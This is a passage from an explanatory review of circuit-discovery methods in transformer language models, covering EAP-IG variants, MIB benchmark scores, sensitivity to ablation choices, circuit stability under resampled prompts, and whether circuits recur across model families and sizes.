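Uniform gradient sampling transferred better on IOI, with a CMD of 0.03 in both models, but on MCQA in Qwen its CMD was 0.20, more than twice EAP-IG's. This mask-learning method mixes each edge's clean and counterfactual values in random proportions and uses the gradients at those mixtures to learn which edges to keep. The gradient averaged over all proportions gives the full effect of switching an edge from one value to the other. Because the other edges are partly ablated at the same time, the scores also reflect some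 joint effects.

Tests on a model with a planted circuit would also have been a poor guide to these results. MIB includes one such model, a small one from InterpBench. On that model, EAP-IG-inputs has an AUC of 0.71, the lowest of the five gradient variants that Arad and colleagues list. EAP with average activations has an AUC of 0.78, second only to EAP-IG-activations, but it does much worse than EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen.

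### Attempts to improve on EAP-IG

Arad and colleagues ran the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition on MIB in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team entered IPE, and the other two built on the EAP family.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a hybrid ensemble that averages the edge scores from EAP, the two forms of EAP-IG, and edge pruning initialized with EAP-IG's scores. On the private test sets, the ensemble had an average CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs, and both had an average CMD of 0.03. A simpler average of the three EAP variants reduced CPR on MCQA in Qwen from 1.15 to 0.79. The paper covers only IOI in GPT-2 and Qwen and MCQA in Qwen, so it gives no evidence on whether ensembles help in Gemma or Llama.

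The shared task's results can make the ensemble look better than it is. The reported CMDs for Qwen on MCQA are 0.04 for the hybrid and 0.08 for EAP-IG-inputs, but the 0.08 comes from the public test set. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.05 on the private set.

Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how they choose edges from them, in three ways:

- *Bootstrapping* recomputes the scores on ten random resamplings of the training data and drops edges whose sign is uncertain.
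- *A positive-negative ratio* fills a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores before ranking the remaining edges by absolute score.
- *Integer programming* finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score for a given size. The usual greedy method adds edges one at a time, working backwards from the output.

On the public test sets, integer programming with a positive-negative ratio lowered CMD slightly in four of six model-task combinations, for example from 0.0308 to 0.0294 on IOI in GPT-2. It raised CMD in the other two, IOI and MCQA in Gemma. The best ratio differed between models and tasks, so each new combination needs its own tuning. Integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores, but these sets were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores don't measure the edges' importance well enough.

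On the IOI validation set, bootstrapping reduced CMD in Gemma from 0.056 to 0.035 but raised it in Qwen from 0.025 to 0.285 and in GPT-2 from 0.041 to 0.097. A circuit may still need an edge whose sign is unstable.

A combined entry with all three techniques scored 0.01 on both IOI and arithmetic in Llama, but 0.45 on MCQA, where plain EAP scored 0.09. Arad and colleagues do not explain this result, and Nikankin and colleagues' own paper includes no Llama experiments. Bootstrapping may have caused the poor MCQA score, since it also raised CMD on MCQA in Qwen from 0.14 to 0.33, although it lowered CMD in Gemma. The team submitted nothing for ARC in Llama, possibly because integer programming scales poorly with the number of edges, but Arad and colleagues caution that missing results could also reflect limited memory or GPU access before the deadline.

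Most of the gains in CMD are smaller than the variation between runs of the baseline. Nikankin and colleagues' greedy EAP-IG baseline scored 0.185 on the public test set for MCQA in Qwen, while Mueller and colleagues reported 0.08 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mondorf and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the published baselines either. A difference of 0.01 between two methods is therefore weak evidence for choosing one over the other on a new model.

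Newer entries from 2026 don't establish one best method. Arora and colleagues tested RelP, the relevance-patching method, on Llama and describe it as the best performer on MIB. Its average CMD over five tasks is 0.08, compared with 0.10 for EAP-IG-inputs, but plain EAP also averages 0.08. RelP beats both only on ARC Challenge, where it scores 0.15. Llama is the only MIB model for which they report CMD.

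*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which is designed to account for interactions between components, and compares it with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot the full model's performance. JuntaLearner has the better (lower) CMD, with an average of about 0.24, calculated from the reported totals. MAttr's average is about 0.92, which is worse than random edges usually score. JuntaLearner also beat exact patching of single components on one summary of the faithfulness curve, which suggests that joint effects matter beyond GPT-2. These circuits consist of whole components, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of edge methods such as EAP-IG.

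### What a good score can hide

MIB averages over prompts, so a circuit can score well without giving the same answers as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) compared the circuit's answers with the model's on each prompt, separating the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. For Gemma on ARC Challenge, an EAP-IG circuit with 1% of the edges gave the model's answer on 80.3% of the questions the model got right, but on only 54.4% of those the model got wrong. The model got 38% of the examples used to find the circuit wrong.

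Part of the gap arises because models tend to make mistakes when their top two options are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can then change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins between those options, the gap often shrank. For Llama on ARC Challenge, with 2% of the edges, it disappeared, and the circuit agreed with 46.7% of the matched correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. But for Gemma on ARC Easy, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained at circuit sizes of 5% to 20%.

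The same problem is worse in GPT-2. On IOI, an EAP-IG circuit with a fifth of the model's edges matched 99% of the model's correct answers but only 42% of its errors under mean ablation. This happened even though Zhang and colleagues had chosen KL divergence as the circuit's objective, which rewards matching the model's output even where the model is wrong.

High faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports running EAP-IG on equal mixtures of two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2. For all ten pairs of tasks, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of at least 0.46 on both. But the circuits found on one task alone often failed on the other, with 13 of 20 scores below 0.30. In GPT-2, the circuit for completing sequences scored −0.47 on IOI, while the circuit from the mixture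 scored 0.63 on each task. If any of these models uses two separate mechanisms for a single task, EAP-IG can likewise merge them into one circuit, and the faithfulness score will not reveal the merger.

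## Does a faithfulness score mean the same thing in every model?

A faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how the researcher switches off the rest of the model. In one test across six model families, EAP-IG's circuits for IOI all recovered more than 90% of the behaviour when counterfactual values replaced everything outside the circuit. The same circuits scored from 0.24 to 1.00 when zeros were used instead. Two models can therefore have equal scores on one test and very different scores on another. The circuit can also change with the sample of prompts, although a different set of edges does not always mean a different mechanism.

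### The choices behind a score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into a faithfulness test:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to put in their place: zeros, averages, noise or counterfactual values
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
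- whether to damage a clean run or repair a counterfactual one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then rescored the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% by mean-ablating whole heads and letting each circuit head run only at the token positions where it was supposed to act. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. With edge ablation at those same positions, the median prompt scored well over 100%, even though this version of the test matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely. Ablating at every position lowered the score, and so did replacing averages with counterfactual values. Some combinations gave scores below zero. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute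 the averages.

A faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average logit difference. But it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second, which average to 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the IOI circuit's score was much higher. The ratio can be enormous when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, which may be why a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and it did better when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came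 second.

The docstring circuit also scored much better under edge ablation with averages than with counterfactual values. The third circuit came from Pythia-2.8B and recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model left it at about 33% accuracy, which is chance for three sports. Counterfactual ablation left it at 0%, because the counterfactual prompt always names a player of a different sport and so pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Even the bottom of the scale therefore depends on the type of ablation. The circuit also scored 0% under counterfactual ablation, but this does not refute its discoverers, who only wanted to find where the recall happens.

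### The ablation decides part of the task

There may be no single correct ablation setting. In one of the compiled Tracr models, the program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An attention head needs each token's position for this, and it gets the positions along an edge from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value on a counterfactual prompt changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the circuit then needs the edge.

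Conmy and colleagues had scored every search against the zero-ablation circuit, even searches that used counterfactual ablation. Those searches were penalized for omitting an edge that is unnecessary under counterfactual ablation. When Miller and colleagues scored against the counterfactual-ablation circuit instead, ACDC and edge-based versions of subnetwork probing and HISP all recovered it perfectly, both on this model and on a second compiled model.

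In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a circuit tested under zero ablation has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Under mean ablation, the averaged activations already do that, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. On this account, a circuit can score high under one ablation and low under the other without contradiction, because it has to do different things under each. How much an ablation leaves for the circuit to do could well differ between models. Miller and colleagues could not test this, since each of their three circuits came from a different model and a different task.

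### Six methods on one model

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026), which introduces CircuitKIT, gives each circuit two scores. For the patching score, everything outside the circuit takes its value from the counterfactual run, much as in MIB. For the ablation score, everything outside the circuit outputs zero. On both scales, the full model's logit difference is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt.

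They ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that replaces the straight path between the two prompts with one adapted to the model. IBCircuit learns a mask. CD-T (contextual decomposition) splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and carries both forward through the model, without gradients or counterfactual prompts. The last column shows how many of each method's 15 top-ranked components are among 15 known IOI heads.

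| Method | Patching | Zero ablation | Known heads in top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |

In this table, changing the ablation reverses the ranking of two discovery methods. EAP-GP ties for first place on patching and comes fifth on zero ablation, while CD-T moves from fourth to first. A researcher choosing a method for a new model would pick differently depending on the ablation. Seth and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues for the claim that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking, but Miller and colleagues report no such reversal. ACDC comes last on both ablations, partly because the protocol forced its set of edges into a fixed number of nodes.

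CD-T's circuit is faithful on both tests, yet none of the known IOI heads is among its top 15 components. Those 15 include all 12 of GPT-2 Small's MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in their test, so finding them doesn't count as recovering any of the known heads. Ranking all the MLP layers highly may also help the circuit stay faithful under zero ablation. But both faithfulness scores are for a much larger circuit than the top 15. Each circuit kept about 70% of the model's nodes, or roughly 109 of 156, and some of the known heads may be among the other 94. The result shows that a ranking that puts the known heads low can still produce a faithful circuit, but not that GPT-2 Small can do IOI without those heads.

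### One method on six model families

Seth and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on one model from each of six families, again keeping about 70% of the nodes.

| Model | IOI, patching | IOI, zero ablation | Greater-than, patching | Greater-than, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.978 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
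| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.951 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

The method works about equally well everywhere when judged by patching. When judged by zero ablation on IOI, it works perfectly in Phi-2 but badly in Gemma, which scores 0.24. Size does not explain the difference, since these are the two largest models in the table. Gemma does not always score low under zero ablation either, as it scores 0.858 on greater-than, well above GPT-2 Small. The gap between the two tests depends on both the model and the task, so no fixed correction would convert one score into the other. Gemma's low IOI score is therefore compatible with its good results on MIB, which uses counterfactual ablation.

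Seth and colleagues attribute the spread to ablation's known sensitivity to the replacement values, but they did not test why Gemma's IOI circuit is so fragile. The general pattern arises partly because the clean and counterfactual prompts are nearly identical, so most components have similar activations on both, and swapping these activations changes little. Zeroing the same components also removes the constant signals that later layers rely on.

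High patching scores are also easier to get with circuits this large. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit keeps 371 of 528 nodes, so a perfect score shows only that the model can do IOI with counterfactual values in the 30% of nodes that EAP-IG ranked lowest. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges. Seth and colleagues compared each circuit with random ones of the same size. On IOI, the selected circuit scored only 1.2 times as high as the random circuits in Gemma, but 7.2 times as high in Llama. The random circuits scored zero or below in Qwen on IOI and in all six models on greater-than, so keeping 70% of the nodes doesn't guarantee a high score. These results don't show how small a faithful circuit could be in each model, or whether the six models would still look alike if the circuits kept only 5% of the nodes.

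A circuit can reproduce a behaviour or reverse it, depending on what replaces the activations outside it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes the model answer "No" rather than "Yes" to harmful requests. When they replaced the activations outside the circuit with counterfactual values, it recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and benign requests. When they used zeros instead, the score was −2.61, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured "Yes" on harmful requests more strongly than the full model did on benign ones. Someone who saw only the 85% score might expect the circuit to keep refusing after the rest of the model was removed.

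Which score is more useful may depend on how a researcher plans to use the circuit. When Seth and colleagues stored the less important components at low precision, selection methods with higher zero-ablation scores preserved more of the models' accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.73 over nine methods), but patching scores predicted accuracy poorly (0.23). When they removed 30% of the heads and MLP layers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, methods with higher patching scores preserved less accuracy on a yes-or-no question task (−0.78 over ten methods). They caution that this last figure comes from one model and one task.

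### When new prompts give a new circuit

Two runs of a discovery method on different samples of the same task often return different edges. The method may be unreliable because the edge scores are noisy and the selection depends on chance. Alternatively, the model may have several interchangeable routes for the same computation, and each run finds some of them. Testing each circuit on the other sample's prompts helps distinguish these explanations. Interchangeable circuits should work on each other's prompts, whereas a circuit selected from noisy scores may fail even on the prompts used to find it.

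Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that circuit discovery is unreliable. They measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 Small one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Single-prompt results are therefore noisy, but averaging removes much of the noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only a tenth of the mean. Small changes in the sample can still move edges near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

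They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, and separately on new datasets from the same generator. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 20 edges each that share 16 have an index of 16/24, or 0.67. The table gives the average index over pairs of circuits.

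| Task and prompts | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, resampled | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| IOI, new datasets | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Subject-verb agreement, resampled | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement, new datasets | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than, resampled | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Greater-than, new datasets | – | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. The resampled rows support this, but the rest of the evidence is weaker. On IOI with new datasets, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B score almost the same. GPT-2's perfect score on subject-verb agreement is uninformative, because its EAP-IG circuit for that task was usually a single edge in their comparison of settings. Replacing one edge also lowers the index more in a smaller circuit, to 0.75 with seven edges compared with 0.90 with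 20. Their standard EAP-IG circuits for IOI had seven edges in Llama and 20 in GPT-2 Small.

It is also odd that resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than drawing new datasets did. New datasets of the same size should vary at least as much, so the two sets of prompts probably differed in some other way.

More basically, the Llama circuits in the resampled rows do not reproduce the model's behaviour. On IOI, they gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 11% for GPT-2 Small. When Méloux and colleagues changed the method's settings in the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuits hardly overlapped, with a Jaccard index as low as 0.07 against the most typical circuit. Yet all five settings that used counterfactual values gave the same error rate, 69%, and the same KL divergence to two significant figures. This is probably because circuits of three to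 12 edges transmit almost nothing in this model, so its output depends on the ablation and hardly at all on the choice of edges. These results are good evidence that a discovery pipeline can return an arbitrary handful of edges in a larger model, but they are little evidence of whether faithful circuits in that model would be unstable.

Seth and colleagues found no such penalty for larger models when they repeated EAP-IG on three samples of prompts. On IOI, the Jaccard index was 0.80 in GPT-2 Small, the lowest of the six families, and 0.83 in Llama-3.2-1B. On greater-than, GPT-2 Small had the highest index, 0.92. These figures compare sets of nodes and would be high even by chance, since two random selections of 70% of the nodes would have an index of about 0.54. The circuits were too large to differ much between samples, whereas those in the other study were mostly too small to work in Llama.

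### Moving a circuit to another version of the task

A model may also use different mechanisms for different prompts within one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants change the complexity of the prompt, such as IOI with three people instead of two. Others change the syntax, such as from active to passive, or replace names with single letters. For each variant, EAP-IG was run on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. Each circuit was then tested on the other variants. A transfer counted as a failure only if the circuit fell short of the target variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise.

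Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither direction for seven. One-way transfer has more than one possible cause. In Llama, for example, a circuit from prompts that add three numbers also worked on prompts that add two, but a circuit from the two-number prompts did not work on three. The three-number prompts may need everything the two-number prompts need and something more. The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence of separate mechanisms, because neither variant's circuit worked on the other.

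Overall, 30% of pairs transferred both ways in GPT-2 Small, 39% in Llama and 23% in Qwen. These percentages depend on the mix of tasks, because GPT-2 Small could do only two of them well enough for the test, IOI and sequence completion. On those two tasks, Qwen had the highest rate instead of the lowest, with five of ten pairs transferring both ways, compared with four in Llama and three in GPT-2 Small. Ten pairs per model are too few to show a real difference.

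| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0 / 6 / 1 | 1 / 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 / 1 |
| Sequence completion | 3 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Entity binding | – | 19 / 31 / 1 | 9 / 39 / 2 |

Each cell gives the number of pairs that transferred in both directions, in one direction and in neither. Llama and Qwen differ most on entity binding, a task that lists boxes and their contents, then asks what is in one of the boxes. In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more edges and transferred better than circuits for distant ones.

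In general, though, edge overlap was a weak predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, but it was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred one way (0.55), so overlap alone could not distinguish those two groups.

Part of the instability under resampling could have the same source. If a dataset mixes prompts that need different circuits, a sample with more of one kind will favour the edges that kind needs. The study tried to group prompts automatically by clustering their edge scores. The clusters separated the two variants in all seven pairs that failed both ways. For the other pairs, circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts.

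### Different edges for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the strongest support for the interpretation that several circuits can express one mechanism. The study had models continue a repeated sequence, such as producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The sequences differed only in how frequent their tokens were in the models' training data. The study ran ACDC three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control condition in five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and collected 75 circuits.

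The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger, but the edges specific to one band also worked on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations from one band also worked in place of those from another. Repeated runs within a single band returned different edges too, and again there was no sign that the computation differed. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern in all five models.

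To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the study included small transformers trained on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised pair, with a cue to show which applied. Direct ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the same procedure found circuits that differed in both their edges and their function. On the copying task, the procedure could reliably detect accuracy differences of about one to three percentage points, depending on the model, but it did not test for differences between token positions or within a single component.

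The study also found that another scoring choice can hide how much circuits differ. Some researchers test a circuit by keeping all of a node's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them. If the circuit includes one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, the test keeps all 100. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Miller and colleagues saw the opposite on IOI, where testing edges gave higher scores than testing whole heads. This may be because they measured logit difference, which can rise further above the full model's value than accuracy can when the test removes harmful edges.

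The results on token frequency and on task variants can both be right. A question about the eighth item on a list may require a different computation from one about the first, while a model can copy a rare word with the same mechanism as a common one. The two studies also used different discovery methods and mostly different sizes of model, so they can't show whether mechanisms within a task become more varied with scale. Such variation isn't limited to larger models, since no pair of IOI variants transferred both ways in GPT-2 Small.

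## Do other sizes and families of transformer use the same circuit?

The same kinds of attention head perform indirect object identification (IOI) in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but the individual heads do not recur, even between copies of one model trained from different random seeds. Different model families seem to rely on these kinds of head to different degrees, though most of the experiments allow other explanations. Whether a circuit recurs in another model is a separate question from whether the method that found it is reliable.

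### What could recur

The heads in a layer start out interchangeable, and chance differences in their starting weights affect which head performs which function. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained six copies of a 51-million-parameter transformer from different random seeds. Besides predicting simple stories, the models had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. All six learned to do this, but they used different heads. In one copy, ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating all 32 heads in the last two layers left it at 83%. In another copy, ablating four heads in the last two layers cut accuracy from 53% to 27%.

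Ablating the heads at the same four positions in the second copy also lowered accuracy, to 25%, and Xu concludes that both copies use the same heads. But a head's number doesn't identify its function across seeds, and Xu doesn't report ablating other first-layer heads in the second copy as a control, so the drop may show only that this copy depends on its first layer.

If models with the same design and training data differ this much, "the same circuit" can't mean the same heads. The Jaccard index doesn't help either when the models have different numbers of layers and heads. Researchers instead compare models by how much heads with a given role contribute to a behaviour, by whether importance scores in one model predict those in another, or by how many heads they must remove to break the task.

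### Pythia across sizes and training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four tasks through the training of the Pythia models: IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. They ran EAP-IG on checkpoints of models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

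For IOI, they also used path patching to work out what the heads do. In Pythia-160M they found much the same three stages as in GPT-2 Small. They then measured how much of each stage the expected heads account for at other sizes and checkpoints:

- the share of all heads' direct effects on the logits that comes from name movers and copy suppression heads
- the share of all effects on the name movers that comes from S-inhibition heads
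- the share of all effects on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate token heads

For example, with invented figures, if the absolute values of all heads' direct effects add up to 5.0, and name movers and copy suppression heads contribute 3.8 of that, those two types of head account for 76% of the total.

The first share was above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, never learned the task. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed steady for the rest of training. The heads appeared at similar points in training across model sizes, and name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

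The circuits differ in some ways. Pythia-160M has no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger models do. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that has already appeared in the text, work against the right answer in GPT-2 Small. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help by suppressing the repeated name. But Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues found heads in Pythia-410M that reduce the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits, so both kinds of head may exist in one model.

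The individual heads changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence, lost that role near the end of training while another head took it on. Performance hardly changed, possibly because of self-repair. Xu saw no such turnover when a GPT-2-style model trained on one web corpus continued training on another. The same five heads passed the test for induction before and after, but the continued training lasted only about half a billion tokens.

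Larger Pythia models had bigger circuits, which were also more stable, as measured by the overlap between checkpoints. The correlation between model size and the number of nodes in the circuit ranged from 0.60 for the pronoun task to 0.90 for the greater-than task. Tigges and colleagues attribute the growth to more heads sharing each role. A researcher who moved from Pythia-160M to Pythia-2.8B could therefore expect the same kinds of head on IOI, and more of them, but would have to locate them again.

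This is the best evidence that a circuit recurs across sizes, but it is narrow. The analysis of roles over training covers only IOI. The test for induction and duplicate token heads is loose, since any head with an above-average score could qualify. All Pythia models learn from the same data, so the similarity may come as much from the data as from anything general about transformers.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

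If larger models reuse the structure of smaller ones, a small model's circuit should help to locate the circuit in a large one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this within the Llama 3, Qwen-2.5 and GPT-2 families on the MIB benchmark's tasks. Their method, differentiable faithfulness alignment (DFA), learns a matrix of weights, W, that links every head and MLP layer in the smaller model to every one in the larger model:

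1. Score the smaller model's components on a task with a gradient method, such as the node version of EAP-IG.
2. Multiply the scores by W to get a predicted score for each component of the larger model.
3. Pass each predicted score through a sigmoid, which turns it into a number m between 0 and 1.
4. Run the larger model on the counterfactual prompt, but replace each component's output with m × (clean value) + (1 − m) × (counterfactual value).
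5. Measure how far the output distribution is from the clean one, using the KL divergence. Add a penalty for keeping many components, and adjust W to reduce the total.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the smaller model has two components, scored 1.0 and 0.2, and the larger model has three. If W connects the smaller model's first component to those three with weights 3, 0 and −2, and its second with weights 0, 5 and 0, the predicted scores for the larger model's components are 3.0, 1.0 and −2.0. The sigmoid turns these into 0.95, 0.73 and 0.12. The larger model then runs with its first component close to its clean value and its third close to its counterfactual value.

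After training W on some tasks, a researcher can use it on a new task without computing any gradients in the larger model. But training W requires running the larger model many times, so the method saves compute only if the researcher reuses W.

Shao and colleagues scored the predicted circuits with CPR, where higher scores are better. The table gives the results on multiple-choice questions (MCQA), using DFA's best training set-up for each pair. "Direct" means running the gradient method on the larger model itself. The last column, calculated from the other figures, subtracts the score of an untrained W before dividing.

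| Models | DFA | Direct | DFA as share of direct | Share of the gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

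DFA scored about the same for all three Llama pairs. It appears to work best from Llama 1B to 3B because the direct method scored only 0.47 in the 3B model, compared with 1.02 in the 8B model. On addition in the 3B model, the direct method scored 0.26, barely above the 0.25 for an untrained W. DFA scored 0.51 there with a W trained only on other tasks, which is a real gain, but over a very weak baseline.

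Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread a computation over more components, and that Qwen's components may be organised differently or have noisier scores. The difference in model size can't be the whole explanation, because DFA scored lower going from 1.5B to 3B in Qwen than going from 0.5B to 3B, a much larger step. In Llama, it did no better going from 3B to 8B than from 1B to 8B.

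The results are most discouraging on IOI in GPT-2, the task and family where researchers know most about the circuit. The direct method scored 1.42 in GPT-2 Medium and 1.30 in GPT-2 Large, but the circuits that DFA predicted from GPT-2 Small scored no more than 0.25 and 0.30, about the same as an untrained W.

The controls show that DFA's gains depend on the learned weights, W. From Llama 1B to 3B, shuffling the smaller model's scores or the columns of W brought most results close to the random level, and so did a simple rule that matched layers by depth. But W might mostly encode which components of the larger model matter on every task. Training a mask for the larger model without any scores from the smaller one would test this, but none of these controls does so. A poor prediction also doesn't show that two models work differently, since the scores DFA starts from may be poor.

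### Four tasks in three families

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, also by Xu, compares three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total, but a router sends each token to only eight of its 64 expert subnetworks. The prompts contain only words that form a single token in all three models.

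For IOI, Xu selected heads by where they attend. The name-mover candidates, for example, are the five heads whose attention at the end of the sentence most favours the right name over the repeated one. Xu mean-ablated each group and recorded how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. As a control, Xu drew ten random sets of heads from the same layers, with the same number of heads in each. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average for the random sets in brackets where Xu ran all ten.

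| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover candidates | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−1) |
| S-inhibition candidates | −33 (−4) | −32 (−7) | +1 (−11) |

The most damaging ablation differs in each model. Previous-token heads, which attend to the word before the current one, are nearly indispensable in Pythia, but removing them raises accuracy in the other two. Xu concludes that researchers can reuse the procedure in a new model but must derive the circuit again.

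General damage is unlikely to explain the 82-point drop in Pythia, because the same ablation left the model's accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged. However, the drop has no ten-set control, and many of the eight ablated heads, out of 128 in the model, are in early layers, where removing almost anything can be harmful.

The increases in OLMo and OLMoE are harder to interpret. OLMo already ranks the right name above the repeated one on every prompt, and OLMoE does so on 99.6% of them. Their accuracy is lower than these figures because other words sometimes outrank both names. Ablating the previous-token heads therefore can't have made these models much better at choosing between the names, and probably weakened the competing words instead. The loss in Pythia might also include prompts on which the model stopped predicting any name.

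Heads that attend to the repeated name may help in all three models, even though they rank as the most important group in only one. Ablating these heads, the S-inhibition candidates, reduced accuracy by almost the same amount in Pythia and OLMo. In OLMoE, it did not change accuracy but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

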